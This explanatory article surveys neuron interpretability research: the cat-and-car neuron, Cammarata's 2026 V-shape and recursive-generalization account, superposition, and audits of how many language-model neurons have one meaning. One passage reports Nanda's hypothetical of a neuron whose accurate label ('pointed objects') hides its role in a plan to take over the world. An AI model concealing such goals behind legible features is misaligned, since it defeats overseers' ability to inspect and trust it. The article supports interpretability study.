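Composition works well for facts with a regular structure, but less well for arbitrary ones, such as people's phone numbers, where knowing related facts doesn't help. Garcia and colleagues worked out a formula that sets an MLP's weights without training and stores facts at the optimal rate. They treat the MLP as a Hebbian memory, which stores associations by adding them all together in the same weights. A network could hold arbitrary facts this way without any of its neurons having a meaning that a person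 could name.

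## The cat-and-car neuron and what counts as one feature

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, neuron 55 in mixed4e, one of the later layers of InceptionV1. It fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. For six years it was the standard evidence that networks put unrelated things into the same neuron. In October 2026, one of the people who first described it argued that the whole field, himself included, had misread it. Experiments can settle what the neuron responds to, but they may not settle whether those responses count as one feature or several.

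### How it became the standard example

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues reported that the cat-and-car neuron responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, October 2023) opens with this neuron to show that neurons aren't a natural unit of study. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* then brought it to a general audience.

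The example mattered in practice because, if neurons are arbitrary mixtures, researchers have to untangle them before they can study anything else. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions.

There were early hints that the mixtures might not be arbitrary. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) notes that many neurons in layer 4e react to several concepts, but that those concepts usually look alike.

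Researchers had also considered testing whether the neuron detects a property that cats and cars share. *What are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of "sleekness". If the neuron detected sleek things, images generated to excite it should include snakes and ferrets. The post reports that researchers ran experiments like this on similar neurons and found only cats and cars. The reasoning is sound, but sleekness is only one possible shared property, and the test also depends on how researchers generate the images.

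### The V-shape account

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published as a working hypothesis on 15 October 2026, proposes that the shared property is a V shape. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of how he noticed it. He opened a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common.

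A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both come to a point. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also excite the neuron. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, adds fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't excite it either.

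These last examples rule out some simpler labels. If the neuron detected animal faces, the dobermann should excite it, and if it detected any part of a car, wheels shouldn't inhibit it. But "V shape" doesn't obviously predict all of these examples either. Dobermanns have long, narrow muzzles and often pointed ears, so someone who knew only the label might well guess that a dobermann would excite the neuron.

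Inhibiting inputs also reveal more about the neuron's incoming weights than about its effect on later layers. Because of the ReLU, the neuron outputs the same zero for a ball as for anything else that doesn't activate it. A round shape affects later layers through this neuron only when it cancels the effect of something pointed nearby.

高 argues that earlier researchers saw only cats and cars because feature visualization can take shortcuts in its search for a strong activation. InceptionV1's training data contain many cats and dogs, so the generated images pick up whiskers and fur, which make researchers think of animals. Cammarata's team tuned the procedure to follow the path along which real images activate the neuron. They also generated images of what inhibits it most.

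This is a plausible explanation for the failed tests. But it also shows that the visualizations depend heavily on settings a person chooses, so ordinary photographs and simple drawings are better evidence for the V shape than new visualizations.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they have in common. This is a weaker claim than calling it a V detector. A V detector should respond to any V of the right size and orientation. A neuron that detects cats and cars by their V shape might also need fur or a windscreen in the image, and might barely respond to two plain lines.

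### The car feature among the dog neurons

The essay also revisits the circuit that gave superposition its name, in which InceptionV1's car detector seemed to pass its feature to a set of dog neurons. If the network was storing the car feature in those dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it by reading that combination.

Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses it. 高 writes that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and remove parts of it. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Dogs filled the visualizations because the training data contain far more dogs than cars. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata counts more than a hundred of these pose neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

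On this reading, the network represents a car by combining properties, much as a layer with neurons for genres and languages can represent a fantasy novel in Hindi. The car detector contributes to a signal for "facing the camera", which later layers use to recognise both cars and dogs. A researcher who labels neurons only with nouns will call a pose neuron a mixture of dogs and cars. Cammarata recommends trying to describe a puzzling neuron without using groups of nouns.

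The circuit is better evidence against superposition than 4e:55 is, because it concerns what the network does with its activations. Cats and cars could share a shape by coincidence, but a network gains nothing by storing a feature that no later neuron uses. It is hard to prove that none does, though, since many neurons could each use a little of the combination through small weights. Cammarata also says this is the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second.

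### Why InceptionV1's last layer was hard to read

When Cammarata and Olah first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. 高 puts the usual estimate at about 5%. Superposition seemed a natural explanation, since late layers have to represent many specific things. Cammarata now thinks the architecture was to blame because it made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made the result look even worse.

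InceptionV1 dates from 2014. Newer designs have changes that help deep layers learn, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the layer only has to learn a correction. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that Cammarata compared InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that has residual connections. The two had the same training data and about the same number of parameters. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer were easy to interpret.

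If the old network's problem had been a shortage of neurons, a better architecture with the same number of parameters shouldn't have solved it. This is a serious argument against superposition as the cause, but superposition depends on the number of features per neuron, and two networks with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of neurons.

The contrast between "almost none" and "99–100%" also reflects both better tools and a better network. Some of the improvement came from the tools, because Cammarata reports that the original InceptionV1 also became much easier to interpret. But the architecture must matter too, because the original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it.

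Changing the size of a network is a more direct way to test for a shortage. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range in size and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so one might respond to many kinds of car. Larger networks had several neurons for specific cars instead.

DeepTech深科技 describes a much more severe version, in which he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The layer had contained detectors for curves at particular angles. After retraining, its ten neurons responded to broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, rather than becoming random mixtures.

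Most of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks couldn't have shown this, because their features were independent. But they also trained some linear networks on features that tended to occur together, and when space was short, these networks could collapse a correlated pair into a single direction. A network trained on real images has many chances to do something similar. Later layers need to respond in much the same way to a hatchback and an estate car, so merging them loses little compared with merging a hatchback and a teapot. We should therefore expect a network that is short of neurons to merge related things first.

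Still, the ten-neuron layer is a fairly easy case for Cammarata's view. Curves are common in images, and common features didn't share neurons in the toy networks either. In theory, rare features are the ones that end up in superposition, so the late layers of the smaller networks are a harder test.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that don't look alike. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing during training and then adds related things, each of which can lead to more. His main example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

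Each step in this chain makes sense, although its two ends have nothing obvious in common. 高 gives a longer example from vision, in which one neuron's chain runs from rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. The connection between rapeseed and broccoli is hard to see without the steps between them.

Superposition also leads to neurons with several meanings, but for nearly the opposite reason. Recursive generalization groups things because they are related. Superposition groups things because they seldom interfere, whether they are related or not. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

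| Question | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs that share a neuron related? | Not necessarily. The best partners rarely occur together | Yes, though two distant offshoots may have little in common |
| Do the same groupings recur when researchers retrain the network? | Often not, since many groupings work about equally well | More often, since the relations come from the data |
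| How does a grouping arise in training? | Features settle together because they interfere little | The neuron spreads from one thing to its neighbours |
| What happens with fewer neurons? | More unrelated features share each neuron | Each neuron covers a broader concept |

Superposition is a good explanation for 4e:55 responding to both cats and cars, which seldom appear together and so would rarely interfere. It is a poor explanation for the cat legs in the neuron's original description, because cat legs and cat faces usually appear in the same photograph and would interfere often.

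A good test would be to train InceptionV1 from many random starting points and check how often cat faces and car fronts end up in the same neuron. A researcher can do this without deciding what "related" means. If V shapes are useful for classifying ImageNet, cat faces and car fronts should share a neuron far more often than two randomly chosen categories. The test isn't perfect, because two features that rarely occur together are suited to sharing a neuron in every run, and the order in which offshoots appear may depend on the starting weights.

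The most direct evidence comes from watching neurons develop. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them grow into what he calls reasonable, adjacent territory. Seeing the steps happen matters because a researcher can find a short chain between almost any two concepts in hindsight. If every concept has 100 plausible neighbours, three steps can reach up to a million others. A neuron that was seen moving from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" is much harder to dismiss as an after-the-fact story.

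Gradual growth alone wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since a neuron could also start responding to an unrelated feature gradually. We would need to test whether the new things a neuron responds to are closer to its existing meaning than chance would predict.

A network could also do both, merging related features first and still placing a few rare, unrelated ones wherever they interfere least. Cammarata claims that this second process is absent or rare enough to ignore, but one neuron can't establish how common it is.

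Some evidence from InceptionV1 suggests superposition instead. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. They recovered curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family, and they split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Cammarata's argument about badly trained late layers can't explain this, because these neurons are in early layers. But an autoencoder can also split a general curve neuron into detectors for particular curves, so a split is evidence for superposition only if the parts are unrelated.

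### Whether almost anything could count as one feature

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

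A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a loose criterion is a problem. Suppose a researcher can think of 1,000 properties that things in images might have, and each applies to a random 10% of things. Two unrelated things will share about 10 properties (1,000 × 0.1²). So it would be surprising if cats and cars had nothing in common. The fact that Cammarata took only seconds to find something is no evidence either way about whether the neuron represents one feature.

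If a researcher considers 1,000 properties that each apply to a tenth of all things, five unrelated things will share an average of only 1,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.01 properties. A description that fits cats, cars, foxes, bullet trains and pool tables is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. But if the researcher stretches each property's description until it applies to half of all things, the average rises to 1,000 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31. "Pointed" is easy to stretch, since most objects have a corner somewhere.

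Inputs that don't activate the neuron help to correct for this. A description that applies to half of all things will wrongly predict a response to about half of these inputs, and the chance that it correctly excludes ten of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

All of this assumes that nobody chose the examples because they fitted. The evidence is strong if Cammarata settled on the V shape first and then correctly predicted that bullet trains and pool tables would excite the neuron, but much weaker if he picked them from a long list of images that excite it and left out those that don't look like a V.

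Cammarata replies that it matters little where researchers draw the line. He accepts that the share of neurons with one meaning depends on that choice, for example on whether related idioms in two languages count as one thing. The choice also affects his preliminary estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in a language model have one main job. He thinks the important question is why things share a neuron, and he suggests treating a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings.

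This reply answers part of the objection, because a neuron whose meanings are related is easier to study than one with an arbitrary mixture of meanings, whether or not we call it a single feature. But "related" can be as loosely defined as "one thing", so we still have to decide which meanings count as related.

Some apparent mixtures can be explained with less reliance on taste. thezvi quotes a case from a frontier language model where Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them, and he reports the same of the Bengali after translating it. This explanation is easier to check than the claim that the front of a car is really a V, because anyone can decode the addresses.

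In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) agree that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a concept. They therefore study the neuron's computational role, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, and treat the similarity of its inputs as a secondary question. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the essay's title suggests.

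For 4e:55, this would mean looking at the later neurons that take its output as input. Each receives a single number, which doesn't show whether a cat or a car produced it. If the network uses 4e:55 to detect a shape, later neurons should combine it with other evidence, such as fur for a cat or metal for a car, and a neuron for bullet trains should also give it a positive weight. If the network has packed two unrelated features into 4e:55, later neurons should cancel the unwanted one, as in the toy network that computed absolute values, where a second neuron suppressed a false signal.

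Shone and Dunlap look only at which concepts a neuron adds to a language model's prediction. By this standard, a neuron that fires for two very different inputs can still have one meaning if it adds the same thing both times. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both a Gospel and a password cracker looks polysemantic if we consider its inputs but fairly simple if we consider only its output.

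None of these criteria addresses Nanda's other worry, reported by Hindustan Times, that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that the picture is complete. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that also forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The label "pointed objects" would be accurate and pass any test on pictures of pointed objects, but it would omit the neuron's most important use, its role in that plan.

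### How to test a description

A description becomes testable when someone can use it to predict responses to images that played no part in writing it. The most useful images are those for which rival descriptions lead to different predictions. For 4e:55, they might include these:

| Test image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it separately detects cat faces and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain lines that form a V | Fires | Silent |
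| Nose of a bullet train | Fires | Silent |
| Flat, round face of a Persian cat | Silent | Fires |
| Front of a car with a rounded bonnet | Silent | Fires |
| Face of a fox | Fires | May fire, since foxes look like cats |

The fox is a poor test because the neuron could fire for it under either description. The bullet train is a better test, and the neuron reportedly does fire for it. Persian cats and rounded cars are especially useful because they could prove the V-shape account wrong. If the revised description is right and the neuron needs both a V shape and some sign of a cat or a car, the plain lines should produce only a weak response, and a pointed cat should excite the neuron more than a Persian.

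The description also has to include the V's orientation. Cammarata and colleagues showed that each curve detector stops firing when an image rotates too far. Turning a cat's face upside down would show whether 4e:55 does the same.

A version of this procedure already exists for language models. In a test that DeepTech深科技 describes, AI agents used written descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new text that should activate each neuron, along with near misses, which were similar but shouldn't activate it. Among the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the text meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. The near misses make the test demanding because a vague description such as "technical language" would predict responses to both kinds of text.

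Even so, new examples written from a description can only test what the description mentions. If 4e:55 also had a second, unrelated function, drawing more Vs would not reveal it. Finding it would require taking a random sample of all the images that excite the neuron, including those that excite it weakly, and checking how many the description covers. Cat legs belong in such a sample. The V-shape account predicts that a dog's legs should excite the neuron as much as a cat's when both form a V.

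Researchers also need to know how well a description would do by chance. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) measures whether each neuron's strongest activations fall into distinct groups and compares the result with a chance baseline. Its index partly depends on labelled categories, so it might well score cats and cars as separate groups even if the neuron detects only their shape. But researchers could test descriptions in the same way, by giving the describer random sets of images along with the real ones and seeing how often it finds an equally convincing theme in the random sets.

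The result will still depend on which images the researchers use. "V shape" and "cat face or car front" might predict almost the same responses to photographs of animals and vehicles, so the choice between them would hardly matter there, but their predictions would differ on a set that included drawings, flames and furniture. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes treating the reading of a neuron as a measurement, with the stimuli, unit and resolution stated in advance.

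The same discipline could help in the dispute over language models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure. If people who had no part in the original audit label the same neurons by a fixed rule, their disagreements will show how much of the figure depends on the neurons and how much on the person judging them.

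## How often single neurons in language models have one meaning

Estimates of how many neurons in a language model have one meaning range from under 2% to about 90%. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but estimates for GPT-2 XL alone include 1.7% and 70%. Both can come from careful work, because the estimates also depend on how researchers describe neurons and how they score the descriptions.

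### How a description gets its score

Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect by hand, so researchers have a second language model describe them. Much of this work follows Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 for both the describing and the scoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines the three steps:

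1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses the description to simulate the neuron, predicting how strongly it would fire.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

The score is the correlation between the two sets of activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

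The result depends heavily on which passages the simulation covers. Huang and colleagues report that the OpenAI team used ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. As an invented example, suppose a neuron activates at 10 on the word "Paris", which is one token in 10,000. It also activates at 3 on a set of unrelated words that together make up one token in 100. The neuron's description is "Paris", so the simulation predicts 10 for every "Paris" and 0 for everything else.

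If each passage has 64 tokens, the ten passages will contain about five instances of "Paris" and six words from the jumble, and the correlation will be about 0.95. In a large random sample of text, "Paris" is so rare that the jumble affects the correlation much more, lowering it to about 0.32. The description is accurate for the neuron's strongest activations, but "Paris" accounts for only 3% of its total output.

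The results also depend on how researchers define a strong activation. They will see only "Paris" if they look at everything above half the neuron's maximum, but about 90% jumble if they look at the top tenth of all the tokens on which the neuron fires. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons. In his experience, weak activations mostly add related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If this is typical, including weak activations would broaden a neuron's meaning without making it arbitrary, unlike in the "Paris" example.

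Some newer scoring methods cover the whole range of activations. The research group EleutherAI uses a test called detection, which combines passages from each tenth of the activation distribution with random passages that don't activate the neuron. A language model then has to pick out the passages that fit the neuron's description. This is easier than predicting an activation for every token, so smaller and cheaper models can do it, and researchers can test many more passages.

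A good automated score still doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into simpler subunits, gives three examples from one of Google's small Gemma models. One neuron scored 0.93 but responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another scored 0.79 and responded to passages about chemistry, biology and software. These neurons were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

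### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People often quote a figure of 1.7% from this project, which Cammarata calls the share of interpretable neurons by the team's "most generous measure". This figure matches a count of 5,203 neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variance in their activations, or a correlation of about 0.7.

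A neuron can score low because it has many meanings, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because people have no word for what it detects. There is good evidence that bad descriptions lowered some scores. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions. More capable models also wrote descriptions that scored higher on average. The 1.7% is therefore better understood as the share of neurons that GPT-4 could explain in 2023 than as the share with one meaning.

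In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe neurons and used it on every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

A high GPT-4 score does not guarantee that a neuron's description is accurate. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons that had scored at least 0.8, and many fired on inputs that didn't match their descriptions or failed to fire on inputs that did. The descriptions still contained real information, since a measure of accuracy that accounts for both kinds of error fell from 0.56 to zero when the team paired the descriptions with random neurons. Among the 300, higher scores did not go with fewer errors, but the narrow range of scores left little room for a relationship to show.

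Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could be used to find groups of neurons that causally affect the model's output. For concepts such as numbers and locations, they ranked neurons by how well their descriptions fitted the concept. They then repeated their activation-swapping test on all the top-ranked neurons at once, checking, for example, whether the model would name a different country's capital.

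Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random on most tasks, and somewhat better only on numbers. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept did far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So the model did have neurons that carried the concepts, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. Changing the answer also took hundreds of neurons acting together.

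### Searching for the neurons behind a chosen feature

We can also start with a feature and search for the neurons that represent it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a feature is present, and a sparse probe is limited to a small number of neurons, k. If a probe works well with k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the feature, but if it needs a larger k, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

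The team probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The clearest single neurons they found responded to context, such as the language of a passage. One neuron fired on French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go, although many other programming languages use that word.

Ablation supported these labels. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by an average of 8% on French text and had little effect on other text. In the largest model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning but contribute little on its own, perhaps because a large model has many other neurons that help with French.

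The result was very different for word pairs such as "social security", which a model needs to detect because the two words mean something different together than they do apart. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such pairs and found many single neurons that seemed to detect a pair almost perfectly. But when they tested these neurons on a much wider range of text, each one fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

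This neuron also shows that top examples can be misleading. When the team searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 examples would probably conclude that the neuron had one very specific meaning.

The model can still tell word pairs apart by combining several neurons. If each neuron fired on a random 1% of word pairs, three neurons would all fire on only about one pair in a million. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fired on "social security". Each also fired on other things, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed.

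Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons in this way because there are many of them, most are rare, and only one can end at any given token, so two pairs never interfere by occurring together. A context such as French, by contrast, is important and lasts for a whole passage. From the toy networks, we would expect a dedicated neuron for French and shared neurons for word pairs.

These results count against Linsefors's view that MLP neurons are not in superposition, at least for early layers. The team also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as their theoretical model of superposition predicts. But the weight pattern is only indirect evidence, and the sum of the three activations shows only that a later neuron could detect "social security" from them, not that one does.

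A feature may also need several neurons because it is composed of simpler features, rather than because of superposition. For example, a probe for living female footballers might need one neuron each for women, living people and football, even if none of these neurons is polysemantic.

Even a nearly perfect probe can be misleading about what a neuron responds to. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with very few errors, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the probe's accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports. Most of these responded to anything about the sport, but the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada instead.

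### Neurons that recur across training runs

Descriptions and probes both depend on concepts that people already have. Researchers can avoid this by training the same model several times from different random starting weights and looking for neurons that appear every time. Neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features should seldom recur.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 trained in this way. They ran each version on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one version, found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation is likely by chance when there are many neurons to choose from, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other version's neurons to get a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation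 exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (a little over 1%) counted as universal. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4% in the small GPT-2. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some fired on words that begin with a particular letter, one when the previous token contained a comma, and one in medical texts. Another made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

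The share of neurons with one meaning could be higher than 1–5%. The researchers say they had no principled reason for their threshold, and a neuron with a clear meaning can fail the test if another training run divides the same subject differently. Suppose one version of the model has a single neuron for sport, while another has ten neurons for ten equally common sports. Each of the ten would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the general sport neuron, even though all eleven are easy to interpret.

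The total input to a universal neuron was usually negative and occasionally very high, as we would expect of a neuron that detects a rare feature. The total input to most other neurons followed a bell curve, which tends to happen when a total combines many small, unrelated influences.

However, a neuron whose totals look like a bell curve could still have a clear meaning if the feature it responds to is rare enough. The team's measure was kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens and pushes the total to 6 standard deviations above average would raise the kurtosis to only about 3.1. The neuron would look ordinary by this measure, though its strongest activations might show a single obvious theme.

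### The audits of 2026

Cammarata's 2026 audits relied on those strong activations and produced much higher numbers. According to Hindustan Times, he used AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can activate both positively and negatively has two.

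Online reactions often presented this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The blogger thezvi, who thinks well of the work overall, objects that the two figures don't compare like with like. They differ in almost every respect:

| Audit | Model | Unit | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | GPT-4's description predicts activations well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | One main meaning | About 70% |
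| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The two audits of GPT-2 XL are the most useful comparison because the model stayed the same. With a sample of 500, chance would usually shift the result by no more than about 4 percentage points, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more generous standard or both.

The standard changed between 2023, when a description had to predict the neuron's activations token by token, and 2026, when a neuron could pass with one main meaning and a few offshoots. Cammarata attributes the offshoots to recursive generalization. A neuron that mainly detects "diy" but also fires on "do it yourself" and related phrases might pass by the 2026 standard but score poorly by the 2023 one, because a short description would miss many of its activations. Scoring the new descriptions of the same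 500 neurons with the 2023 method would show how much of the rise came from better descriptions.

Counting poles instead of neurons can also give a higher percentage. If 90% of poles have one main role and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles will have one main role in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons will have two roles, one for each sign. GPT-2's activation function allows only slightly negative outputs, so its neurons effectively have one pole each. This also makes the 70% and 90% figures hard to compare, so we can't conclude from them that newer models are easier to interpret.

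The type of model may still matter. Cammarata contrasts his results with those of *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A person inspected these neurons and could not form any hypothesis about the median one, so weak automated tools can't fully explain the low score.

Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen estimate also depends on the threshold for weak activations. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He also describes a tool that made the Titanic neuron appear to have some unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the text before each activation.

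Other methods find several meanings in most neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to break a neuron's activity into simple components and cluster them by meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found an average of about five clusters per neuron. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata, since a neuron with one main meaning and four related, lesser ones could also have five clusters. So the same neuron could count as a success in one study and as clearly polysemantic in another.

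### How few neurons a model needs for each token

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs to process each token, which requires no descriptions. inneratom-ai describes the experiment in a forum post responding to the paper.

It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces a single large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, the team kept the 320 neurons (7.8%) with the strongest activations and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

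The 7.8% excludes an additional expert that processes every token, which the team left untouched. With this expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

To see whether other models behave in the same way, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token with the same limit on the loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use all their MLP neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

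| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share can fall while the number rises because the total number of neurons grows so quickly. The largest Gemma 3 model needs little more than half the share that the smallest does, but it has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as large. The increases for different families aren't directly comparable because the Gemma models span a hundredfold range in size and the Granite models only a fourfold range.

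The limit on the loss may also be stricter for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss and 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount. Some of the extra neurons may be needed to preserve fine distinctions that a small model never makes.

These experiments suggest that the model's activity is concentrated on particular neurons. If a layer's features pointed in random directions, its activations would roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the total squared activity. We would then expect removing the rest to hurt the model's performance much more than it did.

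But a neuron that is rarely active can still have many meanings. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features with 500 neurons, and each feature activates five of them. Each neuron then serves an average of ten features. If only four features are present at a time, at most 20 neurons are active, or 4% of the layer. This layer would do even better on the test than the Qwen model, although its neurons are highly polysemantic.

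A model can also do badly on the test even though its neurons are easy to label. For example, a neuron that detects English text has one clear meaning but would be active on most of the tokens in an English book. If a layer had many neurons like this, the model would need a large share of them for every token.

*The Expert Strikes Back* used sparse probing to compare neurons in mixture-of-experts models with those in dense models, and found the expert neurons consistently less polysemantic. The difference grew as the router chose a smaller share of the experts for each token. Cammarata, however, found the two kinds of model roughly similar in his audits.

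One possible reason for the difference is that the router sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. A neuron that receives only punctuation cannot respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the result may not apply to it because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

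## Tracing language-model circuits through neurons

Measurements by inneratom-ai showed that open models need tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict each token well. But a single choice, such as whether "are" or "is" should follow "The keys to the cabinet", may depend on far fewer. Researchers can start from a behaviour, search for the neurons that produce it, and check the result by intervening on those neurons. In 2026 several teams used this approach to find circuits of six to a few hundred neurons.

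### Scoring neurons with gradients

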